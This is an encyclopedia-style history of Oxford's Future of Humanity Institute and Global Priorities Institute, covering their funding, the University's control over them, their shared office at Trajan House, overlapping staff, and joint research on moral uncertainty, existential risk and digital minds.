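# The Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute at Trajan House, Oxford, 2018 to 2024

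## The two institutes and their place in Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) were research institutes within the Faculty of Philosophy at the University of Oxford. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and directed FHI, which opened in 2005 and closed on 16 April 2024. Its staff studied artificial intelligence, the long-run future and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. GPI opened in January 2018 under the philosopher Hilary Greaves and closed at the end of July 2025. Its philosophers and economists, later joined by psychologists, studied how to do the most good with limited resources. Both institutes had close ties to effective altruism, a research field and movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them. The institutes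 also shared funders and some people, and from 2020–21 they shared an office building, Trajan House.

### How each began

FHI started as a three-year project. Tom Ough's article in *Asterisk* magazine, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, traces its funding to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford over £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the University's history. Bostrom, who had come to the faculty as a postdoctoral fellow, heard of Martin's plans from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and made his case to the University's development office. A small part of the gift funded FHI through the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School.

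The institute was poor for years. To bring in money, its three salaried researchers besides the director took on work that interested them less. One of them, Anders Sandberg, wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). According to Sandberg, the Martin School provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for a study of systemic risk in catastrophe modelling, and private donors gave £760,000 before 2016. That comes to a little over £4 million in about a decade, excluding research grants from public bodies.

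GPI was promised roughly that much at the outset. The EA Forum's entry *Global Priorities Institute* dates the institute to January 2018, with a £2 million seed grant from Open Philanthropy (a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving) and a further £2 million pledged by two private donors. Of these donors, the financier Luke Ding committed over £1 million and the investor Shamil Chandaria £1 million. According to the University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens*, Ding's money secured several core academic posts, including those of Greaves and the philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen. Chandaria's money was for the institute's long-term stability.

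Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Global Priorities Institute*, gives a more exact figure for the funder's share of £2,410,953 over five years, including an August 2019 supplement. The grant was to pay for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visiting researchers and seminars.

### Two ideas of what an institute is for

According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers looked for an important topic that nobody was studying, showed that progress on it was possible, drew other people in, and moved on once the topic had a field of its own. Human enhancement was an early example. By about 2010 the institute was winding down most of that work because its likely impact looked small compared with that of global catastrophes and artificial intelligence. In 2009 Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk. Its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became the bestseller *Superintelligence*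 (2014), and AI safety became one of the institute's main subjects.

A topic without a field has no established journals, and few people hold a doctorate in it. This partly explains why FHI put little weight on credentials, mainstream acceptance or what Sandberg calls "the normal academic game". The institute preferred to take a chance on unusual people, and gave them contracts of two or three years because dismissing someone from a University post is, in Sandberg's words, "basically impossible". Perhaps 30% of them got an extension. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

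FHI was different in its early years. Between November 2005 and July 2007 its handful of staff produced 40 journal papers, and Sandberg recalls strong pressure in those years to produce work that other academics would recognise as scholarship. Its attitude seems to have loosened when its funding came with fewer conditions.

GPI's founders wanted recognition from other academics because their plan depended on it. 80,000 Hours (2017), a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, introduced the new institute by describing how the leaders of neoliberalism had invested heavily in training academics to develop their ideas. The hope was that philosophers and economists would similarly take up effective altruist questions, improve the answers, and gradually pass them on to the rest of society. This work is called global priorities research, the academic study of which problems and actions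 should get resources first, judged impartially. Greaves and MacAskill (2017) wrote *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* mainly for academics who might want to work at the institute or with it. When a reader of *Introducing GPI's new research agenda* (2019) asked where to post an objection to one of the institute's papers, the reader was told that any medium would do but that academic publications were "particularly encouraged".

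GPI's job description, *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, accordingly asked for a doctorate in economics or a closely related discipline and an outstanding record of research fit for the top economics journals. The fellow would spend at least half the time on GPI's agenda, have no teaching load, and be an associate member of the Department of Economics. GPI's focus at the time was longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now or, in its strong form, matter most. Longlisted candidates had to answer a recorded 20-minute questionnaire about their interest in effective altruism and global priorities research. GPI therefore screened for commitment to the cause, as FHI did, but also applied the ordinary academic tests.

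According to its closing summary, over seven years the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) held 20 academic workshops and two series of memorial lectures, ran a summer fellowship, and sent alumni of its predoctoral programme in economics to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. Ough calls GPI "less zany than FHI and more academically legible", which seems fair.

Each approach has a drawback. Researchers who need to publish in leading journals tend to choose questions those journals already accept, and in 2005 these did not include FHI's best-known subjects. If researchers ignore the journals, they have little to show a faculty that counts papers. FHI and GPI answered to the same faculty, so the second drawback mainly affected FHI.

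### What the faculty controlled

An Oxford institute of this kind has a director, a research agenda and often its own donors, but it is part of a faculty and has no separate legal existence. In GPI's job description for a fellow, the employer is the University and the department is the Faculty of Philosophy. The fellow reports to GPI's director and has a four-year fixed contract, with a salary on the University's scale (grade 8, at the time £41,526 to £49,553). A director could therefore choose research topics freely but could not simply hire someone at whatever salary they liked.

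The director also could not choose staff alone, because faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels. Sandberg thinks that this, together with the demand for work that other academics could follow, narrowed the range of people FHI hired in its early years. Appointments of senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty were "nearly impossible to arrange". This affected FHI more than GPI because FHI's staff worked on biology, computer science and engineering as well as philosophy. GPI's founders were philosophers with established posts, and they had an agreement with the economists.

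Funding also went through the University, which held gifts for FHI in an account within the faculty. Open Philanthropy lists its 2020 and 2021 grants to GPI as going "via the University of Oxford"; the founding grant went through Americans for Oxford, which collects gifts for the University in the United States. The University's guidelines, reproduced in Christ Church's *Ethical Gift Giving Policy*, describe specific criteria for judging potential donations and research funding. The University also has a central Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding, which must approve any gift from a current student's close family under the University of Oxford's *Policy Governing Gifts from Families of Current and Prospective students*. There is no public record of how closely that committee looked at the grants to FHI and GPI.

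After a grant was approved, the faculty still had to make the money available. FHI's administrators once counted 308 emails that they had to read and write before they could start using a small grant that both the funder and the University had already approved. The staff jokingly made this number a unit, "the Oxford".

Under this arrangement, a donor can restrict a gift to one institute but has no say over whether that institute may hire or raise more money. The faculty could therefore stop an institute from growing while its funders were still willing to pay, as it did when it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020. Under the current donor charter, if the University of Oxford's academic priorities change, it will discuss other uses for a restricted gift with the donor.

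### The 2018 grant to FHI

The faculty's control over hiring directly affected the largest gift FHI ever received. In 2018 Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that had run Open Philanthropy until 2017, promised the institute up to £13.3 million. According to the Oxford Martin School, this was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. It was also about three times what FHI had raised from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors in its first decade. In a note on a later grant, Open Philanthropy dates its support to July 2018.

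The money was for work on technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. It would also fund a new Research Scholars Programme until 2021, for people early in their careers, and pay the full cost of study for up to eight graduate students.

Only £6 million of the total was committed up front, and the donors had earmarked further funds for recruiting staff. Sandberg calls Open Philanthropy's funding "unrestricted", and it may have felt that way when FHI was choosing research questions. But FHI could not use money earmarked for new staff unless it could appoint them, and appointments went through the faculty. Sandberg reports that a large part of the grant was never spent, which he attributes to the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and to the freezes that followed. The headline figure of £13.3 million therefore overstates what FHI could spend.

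### CEA, Forethought and the Global Priorities Project

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was a neighbour of both institutes but, unlike them, was an independent charity and not bound by the faculty's rules. In the accounts for 2020–21, "CEA" refers both to the charity (number 1149828, later renamed Effective Ventures Foundation), which ran several effective altruist projects, and to one of those projects. MacAskill explained in *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* that CEA had earlier been an umbrella for nonprofits including 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity.

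MacAskill helped to found GPI and remained a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In *CEA update, October 2017* (2017), he said that CEA would develop effective altruism as a community while he and his colleagues at GPI developed it as an idea. From 2018 to 2024 he directed the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which promoted academic work in the same field from outside the University.

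The Global Priorities Project, led by Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt, was another nonprofit under CEA's umbrella and a joint venture with FHI. *We are Seb Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt from the Global Priorities Project* describes it as combining research on prioritisation with an effort to connect effective altruists with governments and foundations. Its name and its ties to CEA and FHI make it easy to confuse with GPI.

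The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) merged the Global Priorities Project with several of its other teams, and in July 2016 it set up a Special Projects Division for its research. Its *CEA update, February 2017* (2017) describes the division as containing a policy team under Farquhar and, separately, the Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism. CEA then broke up the division. The policy work on existential and technological risks went to FHI, and Farquhar moved "across the hall" with it. Owen Cotton-Barratt began directing research for another CEA team, which worked on the intellectual foundations of effective altruism. The Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism moved fully into the University.

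GPI was almost certainly the Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism renamed. No document explicitly records a change of name, but the founders, the host university, the timing and at least one member of staff all match. Greaves and MacAskill founded both. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had paid the earlier institute's first employees, including Michelle Hutchinson, and expected it to open in autumn 2017. By the end of that year Hutchinson was setting up GPI, which *CEA update, December 2017* (2017) described as a new Oxford research centre that CEA had incubated and spun out. The Global Priorities Project, whose policy work ended up at FHI, also came out of CEA.

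### The main sources

Most of the inside story of FHI comes from people who worked there. Sandberg warns at the start of the final report that it will be neither unbiased nor complete, and it is plainly partisan about the faculty. It is more credible where Sandberg admits the institute's failings, such as putting too little effort into university politics and making serious missteps in dealing with the rest of the University. Ough is more independent and quotes critics of FHI, but relied largely on its former staff and wrote for a magazine that Open Philanthropy funds. Ough's claim that FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it does not fit the figures. Sandberg puts the institute's peak at around 40 staff, while the faculty, by GPI's job description, had over 150 academic members, about 60 of them in permanent posts. GPI published reports more regularly, such as *Update on GPI's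 activities and plans for 2022*, though partly to attract applicants and supporters. The faculty has published very little. It posted a short notice, the University of Oxford's *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), but its chair declined to speak to Ough, and the University answered Ough's detailed questions with the brief statement it had already issued on FHI's closure.

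## Property records and charity accounts: the move to Trajan House

FHI and GPI moved to Trajan House, an office building on Mill Street in Oxford, probably in the first half of 2021. Both had earlier worked in Littlegate House on St Ebbe's Street. The main records of the move are an undated notice from the University's estates office and the annual accounts of the charity CEA, which leased half of Trajan House and held some of both institutes' money.

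### Littlegate House before the move

Sandberg calls Littlegate House "a labyrinthine office building", home to various small University centres. FHI had started inside and alongside the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and the two at first shared offices in the building. FHI named two of its rooms after Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers credited with preventing nuclear war.

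By October 2019 FHI had run out of room. Sandberg reproduces a floor plan from that month and labels it "the point of maximal density". About 40 staff shared the offices with interns, summer fellows and academic visitors. Staff squeezed in desks wherever they could, visitors worked in the main meeting rooms, and some people had to stand at research meetings. Sandberg remembers the crowding fondly. He often failed to reach his office in the morning because colleagues drew him into conversations on the way.

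GPI was smaller but growing, and by late 2021 it had 15 full-time researchers.

According to *Trajan House*, a notice from the University of Oxford's estates office, the move would give both institutes the extra space they needed to expand and let them work together more closely. The faculty froze FHI's hiring from 2020, at about the time another part of the University was preparing the larger office, so the first reason soon stopped applying to FHI.

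### Dating the move

The estates office wrote its notice while builders were still refurbishing the interior, and expected both institutes to move "by the end of November". The notice gives no year, but it was evidently 2020, because the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2021* records that FHI and GPI completed their move during that financial year.

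The notice could date from 2019 only if the move then slipped by more than a year, which the spending on the building makes unlikely. CEA had spent £324,883 in total on improving leased property by June 2020 and another £1,916,411 over the next twelve months, so most of the refurbishment seems to have happened after that June.

The institutes probably missed the November target. Sandberg dates FHI's move to 2021, during the pandemic. *Trajan House* (Benter, 2026), an update by the building's current manager, also gives 2021 as the year the charity began operating the building. If these dates and the trustees' statement are all correct, the move finished between January and June 2021. The institutes may have taken over some rooms in late 2020.

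GPI's account fits this but is less precise. In its report on the period from late 2020 to late 2021, GPI wrote that it had completed its move "after a long wait" and could now "once again" share a building with FHI, CEA and Forethought, MacAskill's research foundation. This wording suggests that GPI had been apart from at least some of them for a while. It may have left Littlegate House early for a temporary office, or its staff may have been thinking of the months when everyone worked from home. Neither GPI nor the University names an office in between.

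The charity's descriptions of its neighbours are not always reliable evidence for dates. In Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), the trustees wrote that the charity had shared Trajan House with both institutes that year, but FHI had closed more than two months before the year began. The trustees were more accurate in the previous year's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024), which mentions sharing space only with GPI. Their statement about the move in 2020–21 is more reliable because they wrote it to explain specific deficits in that year's accounts.

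### The lease

The University leased about half of Trajan House for FHI and GPI, and CEA leased the other half. Neither institute could sign a lease in its own name.

CEA's accounts show that at 30 June 2021 it was committed to £1,923,909 in future rent under its leases, at £330,927 a year. At that rate, the lease would run for about another five years and ten months, until the spring of 2027. The accounts do not name the property, but it was most likely Trajan House, the charity's main office. CEA had probably signed by June 2020, when it was already committed to £1,128,464 in rent due more than five years later. The University's notice gives no rent or end date for its own half.

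Early on, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants, totalling $776,271, to the University and CEA for an office that CEA would share with Forethought, FHI and GPI. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments of the proposal. Good Ventures lists a January 2020 grant to CEA among the earlier related grants, so the office grants probably date from 2020 or later.

### What the move cost

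The charity held a restricted fund for each institute, which it could use only for that institute and had to account for separately. FHI's fund held £2,410,944 in July 2019, and the institute used only £37,044 of it over the following year. The move then used up nearly all of the fund.

| | FHI | GPI |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Balance, 1 July 2020** | £2,373,900 | £495,547 |
| Spending, 2020–21 | −£249,496 | −£182,340 |
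| Transfers out, 2020–21 | −£2,230,484 | −£721,892 |
| **Balance, 30 June 2021** | −£106,080 | −£408,685 |
| Income, 2021–22 | £299,715 | £0 |
| Spending, 2021–22 | −£843,892 | −£554,937 |
| **Balance, 30 June 2022** | −£650,257 | −£963,622 |
| Income, 2022–23 | £1,623,662 | £2,067,189 |
| Spending, 2022–23 | −£724,002 | −£1,093,369 |
| Transfers in, 2022–23 | £0 | £40,000 |
| **Balance, 30 June 2023** | £249,403 | £50,199 |

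The filed copy of the 2020–21 accounts is a poor scan, but Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) reprints that year's figures clearly, and they match. (GPI's balance for June 2023 is £1 higher than the rows above it imply, because the 2022–23 accounts give the opening deficit as £963,621.)

The trustees blamed the deficits on higher than expected moving and refurbishment costs. They did not explain the transfers to the charity's general funds, which were far larger than the spending. Together with £146,090 from Forethought's fund, these transfers made up all but £10 of the £3,098,476 that the charity moved from restricted to general funds that year. The note on transfers highlights a different change, in which the charity merged many small funds that it held for grants to other organisations.

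The transfers probably paid for the refurbishment. CEA's general funds held the improved property as an asset, so the money spent on it had to be moved there too. CEA did something similar a year later with Wytham Abbey, a house it bought for conferences with a restricted gift of £17 million. It then moved £14,976,340 out of the restricted fund on the grounds that the purchase had met the donor's wishes.

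This explanation does not account for the full £2,952,376 that FHI and GPI together transferred, which was about £1 million more than the charity spent on improvements that year. Some of the difference may have gone on removals, furniture or rent. The accounts do not itemise the difference or divide the cost of the building work between the University's half and CEA's.

FHI paid about three-quarters of the two institutes' combined transfers, roughly in proportion to their sizes. GPI's bill was smaller, but it ended the year with the larger deficit because it had much less saved with the charity.

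### Who covered the deficits

The trustees expected a major donor to cover both funds' deficits in 2021–22. Instead the deficits grew, because the charity kept charging each fund for its share of the rent and running costs. By June 2022 the deficits totalled £1,613,879, which the charity was in effect lending to the institutes. It is unclear how the rent charges related to the University's own lease.

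Neither institute was insolvent. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), both also held reserves within the University. The funds in the charity's accounts therefore mainly show what the institutes' offices cost and show little about their overall finances.

FHI received £299,715 in 2021–22. This was probably a $400,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for FHI's administrative and operating expenses and paid through the charity, since the two amounts match at an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound.

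The larger sums came in the following year, when Open Philanthropy recommended £1.5 million for FHI's office space in Oxford, which FHI shared with several other organisations. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation* dates the award to December 2022. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) lists an income of £1,623,662 for FHI's fund. This is exactly the sum of the £1.5 million and the £123,662 that went out of a smaller fund for FHI's Research Scholars Programme in the same year. Open Philanthropy was therefore almost certainly the donor that cleared FHI's deficit.

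GPI's fund received more, £2,067,189, but the accounts do not name the donor. Two transfers of £20,000 each, one for a workshop that GPI ran with CEA, came from other projects of the charity.

FHI spent about 50% more than GPI through the charity in 2021–22, but GPI spent about 50% more than FHI the following year. This reversal may be an early sign that GPI was growing relative to FHI, though GPI may also have started to pay for more of its work through the charity.

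Open Philanthropy continued to fund office space, recommending grants to the charity of £244,000 in 2023 and $500,000 in 2024, each for "an office space in Oxford". The grant pages do not name the building, but it is most likely Trajan House.

### The building in use

Trajan House has a reception, a main seminar room and a lift to all floors, according to the University of Oxford's access guide. The University and the charity both helped run the building. Benter says the charity operated it, but the reception had a University email address and the University's estates office offered facilities services there. The estates office listed CEA with the two institutes under the Faculty of Philosophy, although CEA had never belonged to the faculty.

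The new offices came into use slowly. FHI moved while its staff were working from home, and Sandberg writes that few had expected to wait so long before they could return. GPI held all three of its 2020–21 workshops online, including one in June 2021, and its senior visitors that year took part remotely. By the time people could come back, FHI had begun to lose researchers because of the hiring freeze, so it probably never filled Trajan House as it had Littlegate House.

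The new building improved on the "tiny lunchroom" where FHI's staff used to talk over vegan burritos. In 2026, after both institutes had closed, Benter described a large cafeteria that served lunch every day to everyone in the building, and considered it important for chance meetings between people on different projects. Much less detail is available about daily life in the building while the institutes were there.

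Besides CEA and Forethought, FHI and GPI's neighbours included Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as a team within FHI. Benter names both as former tenants but does not say when either arrived or left.

| Organisation | Known dates in Trajan House |
|---|---|
| FHI | From 2021 until it closed on 16 April 2024 |
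| GPI | From 2020–21 until it closed at the end of July 2025 |
| CEA | By late 2021; still there in April 2026 |
| Forethought | By late 2021; still there in April 2026 |
| GovAI | Dates not known; gone by April 2026 |
| Our World in Data | Dates not known; gone by April 2026 |

GovAI left the University in November 2021, joined the charity as one of its projects, and became independent on 15 November 2024. It could have rented rooms in Trajan House before, during or after its time with the charity, so this history narrows the possible dates of a tenancy only a little.

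### The building since August 2025

In November 2023 the charity's trustees decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations, and expected to wind the charity down afterwards. Forethought became independent on 28 February 2025. The building then needed a new manager, and CEA, by then the name of one project rather than the whole charity, took over in August 2025. GPI had closed days earlier, so neither of the University's institutes remained in the building. Benter does not mention what happened to the University's half of the lease.

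CEA and Forethought were the main tenants in April 2026. The building also had desks for people from other organisations, including 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Most people worked in private offices or in shared rooms of three to seven people. Benter had room for another three to five organisations, was advertising for tenants, and planned to bring in extra visitors and speakers throughout June.

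## Publications and staff lists: shared people and ideas

FHI and GPI had very few researchers in common. Most of the overlap came from people who stayed at one institute and wrote with a colleague at the other, and from the boards some of them sat on. The ideas overlapped more than the staff did, because GPI took up several subjects that FHI had worked on first, sometimes to disagree with it.

### Who worked where

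The Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* page listed 16 researchers, including the director, on 23 June 2022. Sandberg mentions several of them as co-authors, editors or participants in a joint meeting, but none as a member of FHI's staff. Greaves had the closest earlier tie, having directed a population ethics project based at FHI.

| Person | FHI | GPI |
|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | Co-author only | Senior research fellow |
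| Toby Ord | Research fellow | Co-author only |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Research fellow | Co-author only |
| Philip Trammell | No known post | Doctoral scholar and research affiliate |
| Toby Newberry | Co-author of a 2021 report | Doctoral scholar |
| Patrick Butlin | Researcher | Research fellow by March 2025 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Intern | Research affiliate by June 2022 |

Patrick Butlin, a philosopher of mind, worked for both FHI and GPI. MATS's *Patrick Butlin*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists them as Butlin's two employers before Eleos AI, which studies AI welfare. A later version of the Global Priorities Institute's *Our team*, from October 2024 at the earliest, does not include Butlin. Butlin was a fellow at GPI by March 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Patrick Butlin*. If both pages were up to date, Butlin joined GPI some months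 after FHI closed.

Newberry came closest to belonging to both institutes at once. In 2021 FHI published a technical report by Newberry and Ord, listed in FHI's *Archived Papers*, and GPI published two by Newberry alone, one on asteroid detection and one on how many lives the future may hold. The FHI report does not show that FHI employed Newberry. Trammell was a doctoral student in economics at Oxford, and Stanford HAI's *Philip Trammell* lists only the GPI affiliation.

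### Trustees and advisers

The overlap was much greater on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for 2020–21 lists four trustees who served during the year: MacAskill of GPI, Ord and Cotton-Barratt of FHI, and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy. Three of them therefore worked for institutes whose office costs the charity was paying and whose deficits it was carrying. The charity did not pay its trustees. It wrote that it "collaborates extensively" with both institutes.

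Nick Beckstead joined the board on 1 July 2021. At Open Philanthropy, he had just investigated a £2,391,333 grant to GPI. The money went through the University rather than the charity, but the charity's trustees were then counting on a major donor to clear both deficits. Beckstead had also written reports for FHI in 2014, and later co-wrote a philosophy paper with GPI's Teruji Thomas.

MacAskill had the most roles. Besides the fellowship at GPI and the seat on CEA's board, MacAskill directed Forethought and chaired GPI's advisory board. In June 2022 that board also included Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy and Habiba Islam of 80,000 Hours. Both had left by the later staff list, when all the remaining advisers were academics.

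The charity also had a restricted fund for promoting *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by Ord, who was both an FHI researcher and a trustee of the charity. It earned £14,428 in royalties from the book in 2020–21, which the accounts disclose as a related-party transaction. A small group of people thus oversaw, funded and carried out much of the work, though none of this is evidence of wrongdoing.

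### Joint books and papers

The publication list in the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* has about 100 philosophy papers and five books. Ord or Cotton-Barratt co-wrote two of the papers with GPI staff, and Ord co-wrote one of the books. Carl Shulman, an FHI research associate, accounts for two more papers. The list omits at least one article, a 2020 piece by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord that appears on the University of Oxford's profile of Ord. Even allowing for omissions, joint work was a small part of GPI's output.

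Much of the institutes' shared work was about how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. MacAskill and Ord wrote *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with Krister Bykvist, a philosopher in Stockholm. Their basic proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Suppose someone has 60% confidence in a theory that rates option A 10 points above option B, and 40% confidence in a theory that rates B 20 points above A. A's expected advantage is 6 points and B's is 8, so the person should choose B.

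The two theories may not share a unit, a problem that FHI and GPI worked on as one research group. In the article missing from GPI's list, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed rescaling the theories so that each one's ratings have the same variance. With only two options, the gap between them is then the same size under both theories, so A wins because the person has more confidence in the first theory. Newberry and Ord's report developed Bostrom's earlier idea of an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt used bargaining theory for the same purpose.

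*Essays on Longtermism* (2025) was edited by Jacob Barrett, Greaves and David Thorstad, who had all worked at GPI. But in its report on the year to late 2021, GPI mentioned commitments for 33 chapters, 29 of them from outside authors. Ord contributed a chapter on how to compare different ways of changing humanity's long-run course.

### Growth and existential risk

"Existential Risk and Growth" began as work by Aschenbrenner and GPI's Trammell. According to Sandberg, Aschenbrenner was an intern at FHI when the two explored how economic growth interacts with existential risk. The paper appeared in GPI's series in 2020 under Aschenbrenner's name alone, and the 2024 version lists both as authors.

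The paper's main result is that growth can first raise the yearly risk of catastrophe and later lower it. In a simplified version of the model, society has a level of technology *A*, consumes a share *x* of its output and spends the rest on safety. Consumption is *Ax* and the yearly risk is *kAx*², where *k* is a constant, so better technology raises the risk and spending a larger share on safety lowers it.

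1. While people are poor, an extra unit of consumption is worth a great deal to them. They consume everything, so *x* is 1 and the risk, *kA*, rises with technology.
2. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less. Suppose its value falls with the square of consumption, as 1/(*Ax*)². Raising *x* slightly then brings a benefit of 1/(*Ax*²), and the added risk costs 2*kAxV*, where *V* is the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy.
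3. The best policy makes the two equal, which gives *x*³ = 1/(2*kVA*²). Once this is below 1, society starts to give up consumption for safety.
4. If *V* is roughly constant, an eightfold rise in technology from then on cuts *x* to a quarter. Consumption still doubles, while the risk is multiplied by 8 and divided by 16, so it halves.

If technology keeps growing exponentially, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely, but the risk never falls if growth stops at a dangerous level. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 5,000 years is less than 1%. Faster growth can improve humanity's chances, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous, because people pass through the dangerous levels of technology sooner.

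The result depends on strong assumptions. The value of extra consumption has to fall quickly enough as people get richer. Safety measures have to be powerful relative to the dangers of new technology. If the risk in the example rose with the cube of *A*, it would keep rising for ever. The model also assumes that society chooses the best policy for everyone, while actual governments have reason to leave the cost of safety to others. If the danger comes from each new discovery rather than from the time people spend living with it, faster growth brings the same dangers sooner. The paper is best read as an account of when growth would make humanity safer, and it is weak evidence that growth will.

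### The anthropic shadow

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper on what they called the anthropic shadow. People cannot find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. The three researchers argued that people therefore see too few catastrophes and underestimate the risk.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 planets, a catastrophe strikes half. All 500 planets that escape have observers, but only 50 of the 500 stricken ones do. About 9% of the inhabited planets have therefore had a catastrophe. Someone who estimated the risk from those planets' records alone would put it at 9% instead of 50%, and the error grows as survival becomes rarer.

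Thomas replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this does not bias people's estimates the way survivorship bias does. Adding 1,000 safer planets to the example shows why. The catastrophe strikes a tenth of them, with the same odds of survival. There are then 1,400 inhabited planets with a clean record, 900 safer and 500 dangerous. An observer who sees a clean record should therefore think their planet is 36% likely to be dangerous. An outsider who checked planets at random, and did not need to survive anything, would reach the same figure from a clean record. The records that observers see on dangerous planets understate how often catastrophes happen, but this effect is cancelled because dangerous planets also have fewer observers, which makes existing at all evidence of safety.

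The shadow can return if the universe is large and all its planets share one unknown level of risk, because somebody was then bound to survive somewhere. On one view, which Bostrom's earlier work made well known, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Since 91% of observers in the dangerous universe have a clean record, and 99% in the safe one, a clean record is almost worthless as evidence. It lowers the probability of the dangerous universe only from 50% to 48%. On the rival view, people should also favour universes with more observers, which brings the figure back to 36%. Awkwardly, they would then also have to favour any theory with an enormous population, even if there is little other evidence for it.

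Thomas's reply therefore seems to succeed for a single planet, where both views give 36%. For a large universe, it depends on an unsettled question about how to count observers. The reply builds partly on a 2021 paper by Thomas that rebuts the "doomsday argument", which holds that humanity will probably end soon. That paper uses the rule that people should usually match their confidence to the known chances.

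FHI researchers were already less worried about the bias in their later work. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used the 200,000-year survival of *Homo sapiens* to argue that the risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. They thought survivorship bias was unlikely to change this limit much. But in his 2024 report, Sandberg still describes the shadow as an important potential bias that "will systematically distort our estimates" unless researchers correct for it, and he does not mention Thomas.

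### Digital minds

Research on digital minds (AI systems or simulated brains that might have experiences or interests) largely moved from FHI to GPI. In 2006 Bostrom asked whether running the same conscious computation twice produces twice the experience, and concluded that the answer depends on how the copies run. In 2021 Shulman and Bostrom considered minds that could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. FHI started a programme on digital minds in its last years, under the philosopher Robert Long.

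The best-known result was a 2023 report on AI consciousness by Butlin, Long and 17 others. *Patrick Butlin* (2025), a profile by the Geneva science foundation GESDA, credits Butlin with leading the team, and the Future of Humanity Institute counts the report as its own work. The team assumed for the sake of argument that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. They derived 14 properties that a conscious system might have from leading scientific theories of consciousness. One was a "global workspace" that makes information available to many specialised parts at once. They checked existing systems against the list and found no strong candidate for consciousness in 2023, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

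GPI's researchers later questioned the starting assumption. One of the main arguments for it imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips one at a time. If silicon could not support consciousness, the person's experience would have to fade while they sincerely continued to describe it as vivid, which seems absurd. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2024 that this is less absurd than it looks if consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on brain activity as a whole. The 2023 method would still work for anyone who accepts the assumption, but Mogensen's paper gives reason to be less sure what a high score would mean.

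Other work at GPI was closer to policy. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which Long and Butlin wrote with Jeff Sebo and others, urged AI companies to start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness and agency. Adam Bradley and GPI's Brad Saad examined conflicts between making AI safe and treating it well. GPI's psychologist Lucius Caviola co-wrote a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034. The method was also familiar from FHI, which had surveyed AI experts for years about when machines would match human abilities.

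### Thorstad's criticisms

GPI did not just make FHI's ideas more academic. Thorstad, a research fellow at GPI from 2020 to 2023 according to MINT's *David Thorstad*, became one of the sharpest critics of the case for prioritizing existential risk.

*High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) is about a tension in that case. People who work on existential risk often believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds a tenth of a century. Even removing this century's risk entirely adds only one century, because the later risks remain. These gains are the same for any constant level of risk.

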